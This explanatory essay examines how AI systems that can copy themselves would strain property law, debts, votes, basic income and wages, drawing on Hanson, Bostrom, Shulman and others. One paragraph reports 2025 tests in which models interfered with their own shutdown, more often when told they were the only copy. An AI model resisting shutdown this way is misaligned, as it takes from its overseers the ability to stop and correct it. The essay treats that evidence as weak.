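# When AI Systems That Can Copy Themselves Own Property

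## Property owners that can be copied

Since 2024, several legal scholars have proposed that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make binding contracts and keep what they earn. Unlike a human being or a company, such an owner could quickly and cheaply make working copies of itself if it had spare computer hardware. This economically important difference raises questions about wealth, wages, debts and inheritance that writers on the future of technology began to work on in the 1990s, with copied human brains in mind.

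If an AI contract lawyer with $100,000 in savings and a $40,000 loan makes nine copies of itself, all ten lawyers can draft a merger agreement equally well, and all ten remember earning the money and signing for the loan. The bank still has one account and one debt on its books. Who owns the savings, and who owes the $40,000?

Suppose an AI lawyer with savings and a loan makes nine copies of itself. The original might keep both the savings and the loan, leaving the copies with nothing. Each of the ten might instead get a tenth of the savings and owe a tenth of the loan, or all ten might own the savings and owe the loan jointly. Existing law doesn't settle the question, because no human debtor has ever been copied. The answer would matter to the lender, who priced the loan for one borrower.

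The case is a variation on one in Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Hanson imagined a contract lawyer who lives as software and considers making a copy of herself. He assumed "for simplicity" that the original would keep her unique possessions, such as a painting, a spouse or a job, and that the copy would start from scratch, perhaps with borrowed money. He needed this assumption for an argument about wages and gave no legal reason for it.

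### What the law requires of an owner

To own a thing in law is to have the right to use it, keep others away from it, and sell it or give it away, and a court will enforce these rights against other people. A party to a contract has an enforceable claim to what the other side promised and can be sued for breaking its own promise. Only a legal person can own property or be a party to a contract. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain that most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, such as cars, which hold neither. They found that AI systems were classed as objects everywhere the law had ruled on the matter, so an AI system cannot own a bank account today.

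An AI system is also somebody's property. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that, as a result, if the system tries to strike a bargain, the other party can refuse to perform without penalty. If that party does perform, the company that owns the system can take the proceeds. The company can also forbid the bargain beforehand, or delete the system for disobeying.

Under these rules the puzzle of the ten lawyers mostly goes away, since the company owns all ten and whatever they bring in. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, would keep this arrangement. When an AI system can be traced to its creator, Fagan applies accession, the doctrine of ownership by connection, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calves. Fagan takes a harder case from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which an AI agent spawns further agents without anyone's instruction.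 Cowen suggested that nobody owns those agents. If software on a commercial cloud server has no traceable owner, Fagan would give it to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody.

Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, would give AI systems three rights of their own. The first is the right to make contracts. An AI system might promise a new vaccine in return for computing power, and sue if the computing power never arrived. The second is the right to hold property, including money, because otherwise anyone could seize the payment. The third is basic tort protection, meaning the right to sue over wrongful harm. If humans could destroy an AI system at will, their offers to it would look more like threats. Salib and Goldstein concede that the list is probably incomplete, since an enforceable contract also needs fair court procedure, and they think political rights are probably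 unnecessary. They want to lower the risk of violent conflict between humans and AI systems, and their proposal does not depend on whether those systems are conscious.

Their precedent is the corporation, which can already own property, make contracts and sue without being human. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) gives a reason to distrust the analogy, which is that lawmakers created corporate personhood to pool human resources and limit liability, not to produce economic actors that work on their own behalf. Copying adds another difficulty, which follows from a distinction that Alexander and colleagues draw. The law *constitutes* a corporate person and can dissolve it, whereas it *recognizes* a natural person, who exists with or without official paperwork.

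If AI owners were persons on the corporate model, making nine copies without registering them would add no owners, just as photocopying a company's charter does not found a second company. On the natural-person model, each copy could have a claim to be an owner from the moment it starts running. Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer the natural-person model for some future systems, but only for "suitably advanced, individuated" ones, and it is not obvious that the ten lawyers would qualify. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI system should have inalienable ownership of its own weights, the numbers that training produces, and of the computing resources it needs to exist. It leaves open how to tell apart agents that can multiply. This gap matters because ten copies of one lawyer would each hold an inalienable title to the same set of numbers.

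### What a copy contains

A present-day AI agent has at least three parts that someone could copy: its weights, the instructions that set its role (often called a system prompt), and its memory of past work, either in the running conversation or in files it can consult. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that whoever makes the copy has to choose whether to copy the weights alone, the weights and the instructions, or both along with the whole conversation.

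How alike the two agents are depends on what is copied. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, locate general knowledge and behavioral tendencies mainly in the weights, and an agent's individual experiences and decisions mainly in external memory. A copy of only the lawyer's weights is therefore a competent lawyer that knows nothing about the savings, the loan or the clients. If the instructions are copied too, it takes on the same role under the same limits. If the memory is also copied, it can continue a half-finished negotiation.

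Only copying the full set produces the kind of copy that matters most for property, which is a running duplicate with the skills and memories its source had at the moment of copying. The two then diverge as each deals with its own clients. The parts are also not completely separate because, as Yoshizawa and Kanai note, further training can write experience into the weights, and a different model may use the same memory files differently.

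A duplicate made from the weights alone has a very thin connection to the loan. Developers already run a single model as a great many separate instances, and it would be odd to hold all of them to one instance's debts. A duplicate that remembers signing is a much better candidate for "the borrower", but so are the other nine. Nor is it clear that any one of them deserves to be called the original, a question Arbel and colleagues leave open. (Their own way around the counting problem is the A-corp, a proposed company that humans own and AI systems run.)

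Yoshizawa and Kanai count two systems as the same "functional self" if they have the same memories, beliefs and goals and play the same roles, whatever their history. But they treat each running system as a separate candidate for having a welfare of its own. So being the same self does not settle how many beings there are to care about, and I see no reason why it should settle how many owners there are.

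Copying the lawyer copies its ability to earn and may copy the password to the bank account, but it does not copy the money in the account, which still totals $100,000.

### Children and companies

Humans produce new owners slowly. A pregnancy takes nine months, upbringing and training take a couple of decades more, and children don't inherit their parents' professional knowledge. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that exact copying of software could bring about, in a fraction of one lifetime, population changes that would take humans centuries, provided that hardware is available and its output pays for making more of it.

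A *copyable owner* is a legal owner of property that can make working duplicates of itself. Companies come closer to this in one respect, because founding a subsidiary is cheap and a company can split in two. But the new firm has to hire people or take them from its parent, because it cannot duplicate the parent's employees. The law therefore has long experience with legal persons that can be created cheaply while the number of skilled workers grows slowly. By copying itself, a copyable owner could add a trained worker and a possible new claimant to property in a single step.

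### From emulations to trained AI systems

Hanson's 1994 essay was about uploads, which he later called "ems". An upload is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Hanson compared making one to moving a program to a new computer without understanding how the program works. He argued that copying could make the population of uploads grow faster than their total wealth.

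In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) asked what would happen if the copies of one person cooperated so closely that individual copies accepted deletion for the good of the group. Such a group is a special case of a *lineage*, which is all the copies that descend from one original. Shulman had made a similar argument about intelligent software in general in a January 2010 talk titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) covered both brain emulation and artificial intelligence, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of one of its chapters, summarizes them as separate routes to the same outcome.

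Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) gave the fullest treatment of the economics. Shulman and Bostrom then considered institutions that give something to each person, such as a vote or a basic income, because a population that copies itself multiplies its claims on them. Until then, the owners discussed were mostly hypothetical minds in a hypothetical legal system. Salib and Goldstein, whose article circulated in draft from 2024, and the lawyers who followed them wrote about successors to products already on sale.

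The switch from ems (emulated human brains) to trained AI systems matters because *The Age of Em* assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability. Instead, trained AI systems already do technical research and write software, while nobody has emulated a human brain. It is therefore unclear how much of the older work on ems applies to trained AI systems.

A fixed sum divided among more copies leaves less for each, whatever the copies are made of. Hanson's basic argument about wages depends on workers being cheap to duplicate and on someone being willing to pay for the duplicates, not on the workers having biological brains. Saving an agent's state and restarting it later doesn't require a biological brain either, nor does training one worker and then copying the result.

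Claims about what the copies want are weaker because they rely on human attitudes. Hanson's lawyer agrees to be copied only if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which for her requires some minimum income. The people most willing to live on little make the most copies, so how low wages go depends on how widely human attitudes vary. *The Age of Em* assumes that ems keep the mental habits of the people scanned, so Hanson uses findings about human workers to predict that ems will tend to be married and religious. Shulman's account of superorganisms relies on human opinions about personal identity. He cites a survey in which slightly more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives destruction and exact reconstruction elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

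A trained model has no fixed view of what counts as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five language models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, using 1,200 dialogues for each answer they wanted to instill. The dialogues expressed no preferences and recommended no actions. Before this training, fewer than 1% of the models' responses identified an identical running deployment as the model itself. After it, the figure was 70% when the dialogues identified the model with its weights, 83% when they identified it with its preferences, and 0% when they identified it with one running process.

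Willingness to copy also changed. When Hao and Ho proposed an extra copy that would not improve performance, the original models approved in 15% of responses, and the models trained to identify with their weights approved in 53%. These choices were made in short written scenarios with no money at stake, so they are weak evidence of how an AI owner would treat its savings. But they give reason to doubt that AI systems will share any particular human attitude to being copied. An emulation would inherit its attitude from the person scanned, whereas a developer can shift an AI system's attitude with a modest amount of extra training.

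Emulations also differ from trained AI systems because the person who was scanned may already have had a house and a pension. A trained AI system starts out as a company's property, so even if new laws let it own property, its first money would have to come from wages, a loan or a gift.

### Wealth, income and shares

*Wealth* is what an owner has at a given moment, minus what it owes. The lawyer's wealth before copying is $60,000. *Income* is what comes in over a period. *Running cost* is what an owner pays for the power, maintenance and other inputs that keep it working. Suppose the lawyer earns $9,000 in a year from fees and interest, after paying its running cost. It spends $3,000 of that on things it wants and reinvests the rest, so it ends the year with $66,000. Its *consumption rate* is the share of its wealth that it spends on things it wants each year, which here is $3,000 out of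 $60,000, or 5%.

*Wealth share* is the fraction of all wealth that an owner or group holds. If the only other owner is a human client with $540,000, the lawyer starts with a tenth of the total. The client earns $108,000 from work and investments, spends $27,000 (also a consumption rate of 5%) and ends the year with $621,000. The lawyer is now $6,000 richer, but its share has fallen from 10% to about 9.6%.

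If the lawyer makes its nine copies at the start of the year and everything is divided equally, each of the ten has $6,000, ignoring the cost of hardware. This fall in wealth per copy is *dilution*. The lineage still has $60,000, a tenth of all wealth, and it has ten lawyers looking for work.

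## What a new copy owns

What a new copy starts with depends on what is being shared. If an AI lawyer makes nine copies of itself and the ten split its savings equally, each has a tenth of the money but all of the legal training.

An owner can divide money, land and company shares with its copies, but it sometimes loses more than the portion it gives away. For example, an owner with 60% of a company's shares controls the company. If it splits them evenly with nine copies, each of the ten holds 6%, and they keep control only as long as they vote together.

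A new copy has the original's skills and knowledge. *The Duplicator* describes copies of Beyoncé who make "as many albums as the market could support", perhaps specializing in different genres. Copying doesn't harm the original singer's voice, but the price of a Beyoncé album depends partly on how many there are. Hanson thought a large family of copies might do badly in creative trades because its members would think too much alike, but that many standardized workers might have an advantage in contract law, especially in building a reputation.

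Some know-how is worth money only while few others have it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that a set of copies may live mainly off the intellectual property they embody, and that pirates could take its value in a single theft. A copy could do the same damage to the others by selling what it knows. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to restrict such sales, though their reason is to preserve the incentive to invest in training AI systems. With a patent, by contrast, ten copies can all know how the invention works, but they have to share one stream of license fees.

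Copying multiplies *per-head claims*, which are entitlements given to each person, such as a vote or a basic income. If the law counts each copy as a person, ten copies have ten votes, and everyone else's vote counts for less.

### Ten copies and a million dollars

If an AI system has $1,000,000 invested at 5% and a skill that earns $100,000 a year above its running cost, its income is $150,000 a year. If it then makes nine copies of itself at no cost and divides the capital equally, each of the ten has $100,000 invested. Each one's income then depends on how much its skill still earns above its running cost.

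| | Margin per copy | Investment income per copy | Total per copy | Total for the lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Ten copies, pay unchanged | $100,000 | $5,000 | $105,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Ten copies, margin falls to $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 | $150,000 |
| Ten copies, margin falls to nothing | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |

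In general, if *n* copies (counting the original) share capital *K* at a rate of return *r*, and each earns a margin *m*, then each copy's income is *rK/n* + *m* and the lineage's is *rK* + *nm*. Dilution reduces only the first term, *rK/n*. The lineage has more income than the original had alone as long as the margin falls by less than a factor of *n*, which here means that the margin stays above $10,000. Each copy has less income than the original had, even if pay doesn't fall.

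The gain at unchanged pay is so large because most of this owner's wealth is skill. At a 5% return, $2,000,000 of capital would yield $100,000 a year, so the skill is worth twice as much as the investments for as long as the margin lasts. Hanson expected most wealth in a world without human-level AI to be the ability to work.

The lineage may do best with fewer than ten members. Suppose the amount each member earns above its running cost drops by $10,000 a year with each copy added, reaching $10,000 when there are ten. The lineage's income then peaks at $350,000 with five or six members. A seventh could still earn $40,000 above its running cost, so a member that cared only about its own new copy would make it, and the lineage's income would fall to $330,000. Hanson suggested that some families would therefore make decisions about copying centrally instead of leaving them to each member.

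### Who starts with the capital

The lineage totals in the table would be the same if the original kept the whole $1,000,000. With a margin of $10,000, the original would have $60,000 a year and each of the nine copies would have $10,000, for the same total of $150,000. The starting rule determines which members are rich, and so affects how willing an owner is to copy itself.

The rules below matter only if the law treats the copy as a new owner. If the copy is another instance of the same person, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom leave open, it has no separate claim to an endowment.

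In 1994, Hanson stipulated that the original keeps everything, though he allowed that it might choose to give the copy something. For an owner that cares only about its own income, copying then costs only the income it loses when the copies compete with it for work. The owner also gains nothing from the copies unless it values their company or takes a share of their earnings. The copies start with a skill but no savings, so a bad year could leave them unable to pay for their own power.

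In *Em Redistribution*, a blog post he wrote while finishing *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that society would mostly leave such inequality to the lineage, much as it leaves inequality between siblings to their parents. He says financial inequality between American siblings is three times that between families. But siblings differ in ability and luck, whereas here one of ten equally able workers would have a million dollars because of a legal rule about which came first.

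*Equal division* avoids that. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from his book *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines an AI person called Shriya who duplicates herself. He thinks half of her money should "maybe, probably" go to the duplicate, because the second Shriya seems to deserve the same rights as the first and because he worries about people making oppressed duplicates of themselves. A Shriya who loves science and hates housework might otherwise create a duplicate to do the housework, who would be miserable but couldn't afford to leave.

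Under equal division, the first copy in the example above would take $500,000 of the original's capital and reduce its income by $25,000 a year, even if its pay stayed the same. An owner concerned only with its own income would decline to copy itself, or would move its money into a company first. The rule would matter little to an owner that regards the copy's money as still its own.

Some evidence from humans suggests that dilution discourages reproduction. The French Revolution required inheritances to be divided equally among all children, including daughters. *Revolutionary Transition* (Gay, Gobbi and Goñi, 2026) compares places that had different inheritance rules before the reforms, and estimates that the reforms reduced completed fertility by half a child. Its full abstract lists the wish to avoid splitting up land as a key mechanism. The effect could well be weaker for copyable owners,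 because a copy takes a share of the capital but can start earning at once, whereas a French farmer's child took a share of the land and also needed years of feeding.

Alternatively, the owner could settle the terms *by prior agreement*, before it copies itself. Every copy would then remember having agreed to them. An owner that expected to care equally about all ten would also have reason to choose terms that none of them would resent. But a contract needs at least two parties, and only one exists at the time of signing. Alexander and colleagues also list continuous identity among the things that contractual obligations require of a legal person, and copying could clearly disrupt it. A trust might work better, since people can already put property in trust for children who have not been born.

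The incentive this creates depends on the terms. If the copies start with nothing and pay the original 40% of their margin, and rates of pay don't change, the original's income rises from $150,000 to $510,000 and each copy keeps $60,000. An owner free to set such terms would have a strong reason to make copies, and the less it let them keep, the stronger that reason would be. Bostrom and Shulman doubt that consent is enough protection, because an unusually compliant individual could copy itself to form "an enormous exploited underclass".

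Under *common ownership*, nobody divides the capital. The copies might own it jointly, or an entity might own it and let them use it. The A-corp proposed by Arbel and colleagues is one such entity. Its human owners give an AI manager a master key, a cryptographic credential for spending the company's money and signing its contracts. The manager can issue limited permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100. A new copy would start with a permission but no property. The manager would have reason to make copies whenever they raised the company's total income, and to keep the master key from any copy whose goals it doubted. Arbel and colleagues don't expect every copy to have its own A-corp, because each one would cost money to register and fund.

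Joint ownership without a manager is less stable, because an equal share of a common fund is a per-head claim, and a member can claim more of the fund by copying itself, at the other members' expense. Suppose the margin has fallen to zero and ten copies share the $50,000 from their investments, $5,000 each. If one of them makes ten more copies, twenty share the same $50,000 and get $2,500 each. The copier and its new copies get $27,500 between them, and the other nine see their combined income halved to $22,500.

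### Votes and welfare payments

The same thing can happen to a whole country. If the state pays every person a basic income of $20,000 a year, the owner in the example receives $20,000 before it copies itself, and the ten receive $200,000 in total afterward. Even if the margin on their skill falls to zero, the lineage's income is $250,000 a year, compared with $170,000 if the owner had made no copies. Without the basic income, copying would have cut the lineage's income by two-thirds.

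The extra $180,000 comes from taxpayers or, if the budget is fixed, from the other recipients. A fixed budget of $20 million, for example, gives 1,000 people $20,000 each. If one of them makes 9,000 copies, there are 10,000 recipients, and each gets $2,000. The lineage collects slightly more than $18 million, and the other 999 people each lose nine-tenths of their payment.

A human cannot live on $2,000 a year in a rich country, but a digital mind might. Shulman and Bostrom argue that an equal stipend would have to fall below human subsistence, toward the subsistence level of a digital mind. Adjusting the stipend for need makes things worse for humans if the money goes where it buys the most life, because the amount that supports a human for a day may support a digital mind for a year. Shulman and Bostrom call digital minds' claims on transfer payments "effectively insatiable" because the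 digital population could keep growing until the money ran out.

This argument needs two premises. First, the copies must have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans do, which Shulman and Bostrom assume for the sake of argument. Someone who thinks AI systems have no moral status could refuse to pay them. Second, the payment must exceed the cost of running and hosting a copy. If that cost were $30,000 a year, a basic income of $20,000 would cover only part of it.

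A right to own property also doesn't entitle an AI system to things allotted per person, such as a vote or a welfare payment. The rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems include neither, so an AI system could own a million dollars and have no claim on the state's budget.

Voting rights are especially important because voters can change the rules on everything else. Shulman and Bostrom note that under ordinary democratic principles, a large majority of digital minds would be entitled to control both transfer payments and the system of property rights. A lineage that had divided its capital among so many copies that each had almost none could then vote to take other people's. Hanson wrote in 1994 that "one man, one vote" might need substantial modification, but added that large families of copies would at least have obvious candidates to represent them.

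The copies need not last long, either. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel argues that frameworks of individual rights need stable, countable persons. His 2015 blog post, *how robots and monsters might break*, illustrates the problem with what he calls a fission/fusion monster. It splits into a million individuals, each of which claims one vote and one cookie from the dole, and they then merge into one individual that has had all the cookies. A copyable owner could get much the same result without merging if each copy handed over its payment and then shut itself down. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel imagines a wealthy robot that makes a million duplicates just in time for an election, or the day before a census.

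Shulman and Bostrom argue that state limits on copying may be acceptable for digital minds if similar limits would be acceptable for humans. They imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. They think societies would then limit reproduction, since otherwise a few people would bankrupt the welfare system. Their examples of limits are a bond posted in advance to cover the offspring's needs, a quota of permits, and a rule that a creator must share its vote with its copies. Under that rule, a vote would be divided as money is, so ten copies would each have a tenth of a vote.

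In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the production. They also think that a universal safety net would require limits on the reproduction of digital minds in the short run, whereas with humans the problem arises only in the very long run. They think two beings can have the same moral status even if the law treats them differently for practical reasons. For instance, the law could limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them.

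### Passwords, licenses and spouses

Some possessions don't fit any of these patterns neatly. If all ten copies remember the password to the bank account, any of them can empty it, whatever their legal shares. An A-corp would have the same problem if someone copied its manager while the manager had the master key in memory. Arbel and colleagues want banks and other counterparties to check only the credential, not which AI system is presenting it, so each copy could bind the company. The obvious precaution is to change the password before copying, or to keep it where the copying process doesn't reach.

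A copy of a licensed AI lawyer would know everything the bar exam tested, but the examiners licensed only one lawyer. If copies automatically received the license, a single exam could lead to a thousand licensed lawyers, so the examiners would have to decide whether copies may practice.

A new copy starts with the original's reputation, since clients who trusted the original have the same grounds for trusting the copy. Their reputations remain linked, so if one copy cheats a client, people will reasonably wonder about the others. Bostrom and Shulman think related copies might share rights and responsibilities in a reputation, just as the law holds people responsible for what they did when they were younger. The comparison works best soon after copying. Once two copies have spent ten years in different jobs, the conduct of one may be little guide to the conduct of the other.

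A board seat, a club membership, a job and a marriage all depend on someone else's agreement. Hanson let the original keep its spouse and job. In Schwitzgebel's example, Shriya's partner finds herself in what seems to be a polyamorous relationship with two Shriyas. Neither outcome follows from copying alone. The club agreed to one member and the partner to one spouse, and each can refuse a second.

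### Why an owner might choose to be poorer

If the margin falls to $10,000, one owner with $150,000 a year becomes ten with $15,000 each. An owner that wanted a high income for itself would regret this, but one that wanted more copies of itself would have gained nine without reducing the lineage's total income. Hanson compared such owners to parents, who choose to have children even though they would be richer and have more leisure without them. He argued that falling wealth per copy would not be bad from the owners' point of view, because they had chosen it.

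An owner might also care about something other than its own income or the number of copies. Arbel and colleagues call a goal *indexical* if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has an indexical goal, because a friend's climb wouldn't satisfy it. An AI system that wants a disease cured, and doesn't mind who cures it, has a non-indexical goal. For that owner, ten researchers with $15,000 each may be much better than one with $150,000, because the lineage has the same budget and ten times the labor.

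Arbel and colleagues take tests from 2025 as a sign that some AI models extend self-interested concern to their copies, but the evidence is weak. In these tests, Palisade Research gave models the opportunity to interfere with their own shutdown. Models that already interfered did so more often when told in the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. However, the added wording also made the shutdown sound more final, and nobody asked the models to give up anything for a copy's benefit.

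If each copy counts as a person, one rich person becomes ten poor ones. A benefit for everyone with an income under $20,000 would have paid the original nothing but would now pay all ten, although together they earn exactly what the original did. Hanson noticed this problem when he proposed taxing copies to compensate the people they displaced, since a tax assessed per copy would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich.

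In *Em Redistribution*, Hanson expects that the few people with very large lineages will have copies that earn close to subsistence, while most other people will make only a few copies and leave each well off. Transfers based on individual income would then take money from the descendants of less successful humans and give it to the descendants of more successful ones.

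## When making a copy pays, and what happens to wages

Each copy of the AI lawyer needs computer hardware to run on, and someone has to pay for it. In money terms, a copy is worth making if it earns more in a year than its running cost plus the yearly cost of its hardware. That yearly cost is the price of the hardware times the sum of two rates. One is interest, meaning what a lender charges or what the money would have earned elsewhere. The other is depreciation, the share of its value that the hardware loses in a year as it wears out and cheaper machines appear. For a wage *w*, a running cost *c*, a hardware price *P*, an interest rate *r* and a depreciation rate *d*, copying pays when

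*w* > *c* + *P*(*r* + *d*).

Suppose the hardware costs $50,000, annual interest is 10%, annual depreciation is 20% and running a copy costs $5,000 a year. Interest and depreciation come to $15,000 a year, so a copy has to earn more than $20,000 a year to be worth making. If contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, a new copy doing their work at that rate has $95,000 left after its running cost and can pay back the hardware in a little over six months.

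At that wage many people would want to make copies, and as more lawyers compete for the same clients, fees fall. Copying stays profitable until the wage falls to $20,000, the *subsistence wage*, which just covers a copy's running and hardware costs. If clients spend $100 million a year on contracts whatever the price, they employ 1,000 lawyers at the old wage and 5,000 at the new one. If the price of hardware then halves, the subsistence wage falls to $12,500 and the number of lawyers rises to 8,000. A human lawyer who does the same work can charge no more than a copy does.

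The $20,000 floor applies only to copies that nobody has made yet. Once someone has bought the hardware, a copy is worth running at any wage above $5,000, even if it never earns back the purchase price. If investors build too much hardware, wages can drop below $20,000 for a while, at the investors' expense. Investors also lose when hardware prices fall. At a wage of $12,500, a copy on an old $50,000 machine has $7,500 a year left to pay for the hardware, half the $15,000 its lender expected.

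Lenders who expect hardware prices to fall will ask for more at the start. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* derives a version of the copying condition in which hardware never wears out and loses value only because new hardware gets cheaper. If prices halve every two years, that loss is about 35% a year. With interest at 10%, a $50,000 machine then costs roughly $22,000 a year instead of $15,000. Rapidly falling prices therefore make a copy less attractive today, because the buyer could wait, but they also lower the wage at which a copy will be profitable later.

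### Copies that start in debt

The condition so far leaves out what the copy wants. The contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 essay agrees to be copied only if she expects the copy to earn enough for a life worth living.

The copy doesn't need savings, because it can borrow the $50,000 for its hardware. At a wage of $30,000, it pays $15,000 a year for the hardware and $5,000 to keep running, which leaves $10,000 to spend on itself. If the lawyer thinks $8,000 is enough for a decent life, she will agree to be copied until the wage falls to $28,000. Hanson noted that the loan might come from the original or anyone else, and that it might look more like a joint investment, with the lender sharing the risk.

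Another lawyer, just as good, might be content with $1,000 a year. Her copies are still worth making at $21,000, and they take the work from everyone who holds out for more. Refusing to be copied does not protect the first lawyer's income, since her clients can hire the second lawyer's copies. Hanson concluded that even a few willing originals would push wages down near the lowest wage any of them would accept, as long as there were too many of them to conspire to keep wages high. Most of the previous lawyers could lose their jobs while the total number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of the new ones would be copies of one person.

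Lenders would speed this up. A copy that spends little on itself has more left for repayments, so Hanson expected investors to seek out "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values". Trades in which no upload had training wouldn't be safe for long either, because investors could fund copies to learn any trade whose wage covered the cost of learning it.

Hanson saw two places where the fall could stop. Wages might reach a level at which almost no capable upload thought another copy worth making. Failing that, they would fall until a copy could not live on less without becoming so much less productive that it earned less still. He thought the first barrier would give way, because the people willing to go below it would make up more and more of the population. (Over many rounds of copying, he also expected selection for whatever values bring the highest long-term financial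 return.)

The barrier looks even weaker for trained AI systems, because a developer doesn't have to search for an original that demands little. Hao and Ho's fine-tuning more than tripled how often models approved an extra copy. If a developer could also train a model to want nothing for itself, the wage would fall to just $20,000.

### The population explosion

At a wage of $100,000, a lineage that spent everything on new hardware could double in a little over six months without borrowing. If wages held, it would pass 500 members within five years, and loans would let it grow faster. But wages would not hold, which is the point of Hanson's population argument.

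Income per person has risen for the last few centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Hanson thought Darwinian selection would eventually favor humans who want very large families, and he cites the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. But he expected this to take many generations, and the economy could keep growing faster than the population for a long time. The number of uploads, however, could grow as fast as factories could build hardware and lenders could pay for it, so wealth per upload could fall even as total wealth rose.

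Hanson turned this into a growth model, which he announced in 1998 under the title *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. Output *Y* depends on general technology *A*, labor *L*, ordinary computers *M* and all other capital *K*:

*Y* = *A* *L*ᵅ *K*ᵝ *M*ᵞ.

The exponents set how much each input matters. Labor is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them, and each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. While computers are expensive, a machine worker would cost more than it earned, so nobody makes one. Human wages rise along with output per person in this period, and ordinary computers make human workers more productive. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until a dollar spent on them earns the same as a dollar spent on ordinary computers. From then on, the wage equals the yearly cost of a machine worker's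 computer and falls as fast as computer prices do.

Hanson used values he considered conservative: exponents of 0.25 for labor, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers, and computer prices that halve every two years. With these values, the economy grows by 4.3% a year without machine workers and by 45% with them, which shortens its doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. The number of machine workers has to grow faster than output because each one earns less every year. At these rates, that number doubles about every ten months.

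In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) gives the intuition for the faster growth. Factories can make machines quickly but not people, and a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than a worker with 500, so the supply of workers limits growth. If factories could also make workers, this limit would disappear.

Some of the model's assumptions favor copying, such as that hardware never wears out and that factories can produce it instantly. The model also has no new kinds of jobs, though Hanson tried a version in which some jobs stay exclusively human, perhaps because customers pay for the status of human service. In that version, human wages can keep rising with output, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

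In this model, a machine worker's wage does not depend on who owns the worker. Hanson observes that whoever pays for the machine has to recover the money from its wages, either because they own it or because it is autonomous and repays its debts. Giving AI systems the right to own property would therefore not, by itself, raise their pay above the floor.

### How close to the floor?

Hanson's estimate in *The Age of Em* is looser than the 1994 argument suggests. He expects almost all wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of renting hardware and paying for its utilities, once ems made from 1,000 people compete for jobs and developers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds. The lawyer's wage could then be anywhere from $20,000 to $80,000.

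Part of the gap comes from costs that the simple condition leaves out. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that the wage for each type of job must also cover the cost of training one em for it, split evenly among the trained copies, and whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

Hanson told io9 that an em that works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that also rests for sixteen, and he expected most working ems to be short-lived. His floor is a price per unit of work, so a worker that never sleeps can accept less per hour without being any poorer. AI agents already have this saving because they don't need sixteen hours of rest.

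Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reaches a similar result from fewer assumptions. *Superintelligence 17*, an online summary of the first part of his chapter 11, lists them as cheap substitutes for human workers, rapid introduction of those substitutes, little regulation and strong protection of property. Human labor would then earn about as much as its substitutes cost, perhaps less than a human needs to live on. Bostrom adds that if new minds draw on a common pool, such as a basic income, the population will probably grow until resources run short. Making parents pay for their offspring themselves can avoid this.

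Because of the loans Hanson describes, making parents pay for their copies does little for wages. A copy that can earn $21,000 doesn't need its parent's money, because a lender will pay for its hardware. The rule does stop copies that could not support themselves, which a common pool would also fund, but wages fall to the floor under either arrangement.

### Who receives the gain

When the wage is $100,000, a new copy brings in $80,000 a year more than it costs. A single lender can ask for most of this. If several lenders compete, they get only their 10%, and the copy keeps the $80,000 or passes it to the original, as the two have agreed.

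As copying continues, the gain moves to the clients, who get five times as much legal work for their $100 million once the wage falls to $20,000. If the first 1,000 lawyers are human and keep working, they now earn $20 million between them instead of $100 million. The 4,000 copies earn $80 million but keep almost none of it, because $60 million pays for hardware and $20 million for power and other running costs.

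This assumes that anyone can buy hardware for $50,000, its production cost. If chip factories are running at full capacity, would-be owners of copies bid against each other for the existing chips. The most they can pay is (*w* − *c*)/(*r* + *d*), which is the copying condition solved for the hardware price. At a wage of $65,000, that is $200,000 for hardware that costs $50,000 to make. The copy still earns $65,000, but after paying for its hardware it is no better off than at the floor, and the chip owner takes the difference.

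High chip prices encourage companies to build more chip factories. As supply grows, the price falls back toward the cost of production, and the advantage passes to the owners of whatever remains hard to expand. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, identifies these long-run constraints as fundamental resources such as land and energy. It puts the chance that human wages fall below human subsistence at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are guesses about pay, and humans with other income could still live well.

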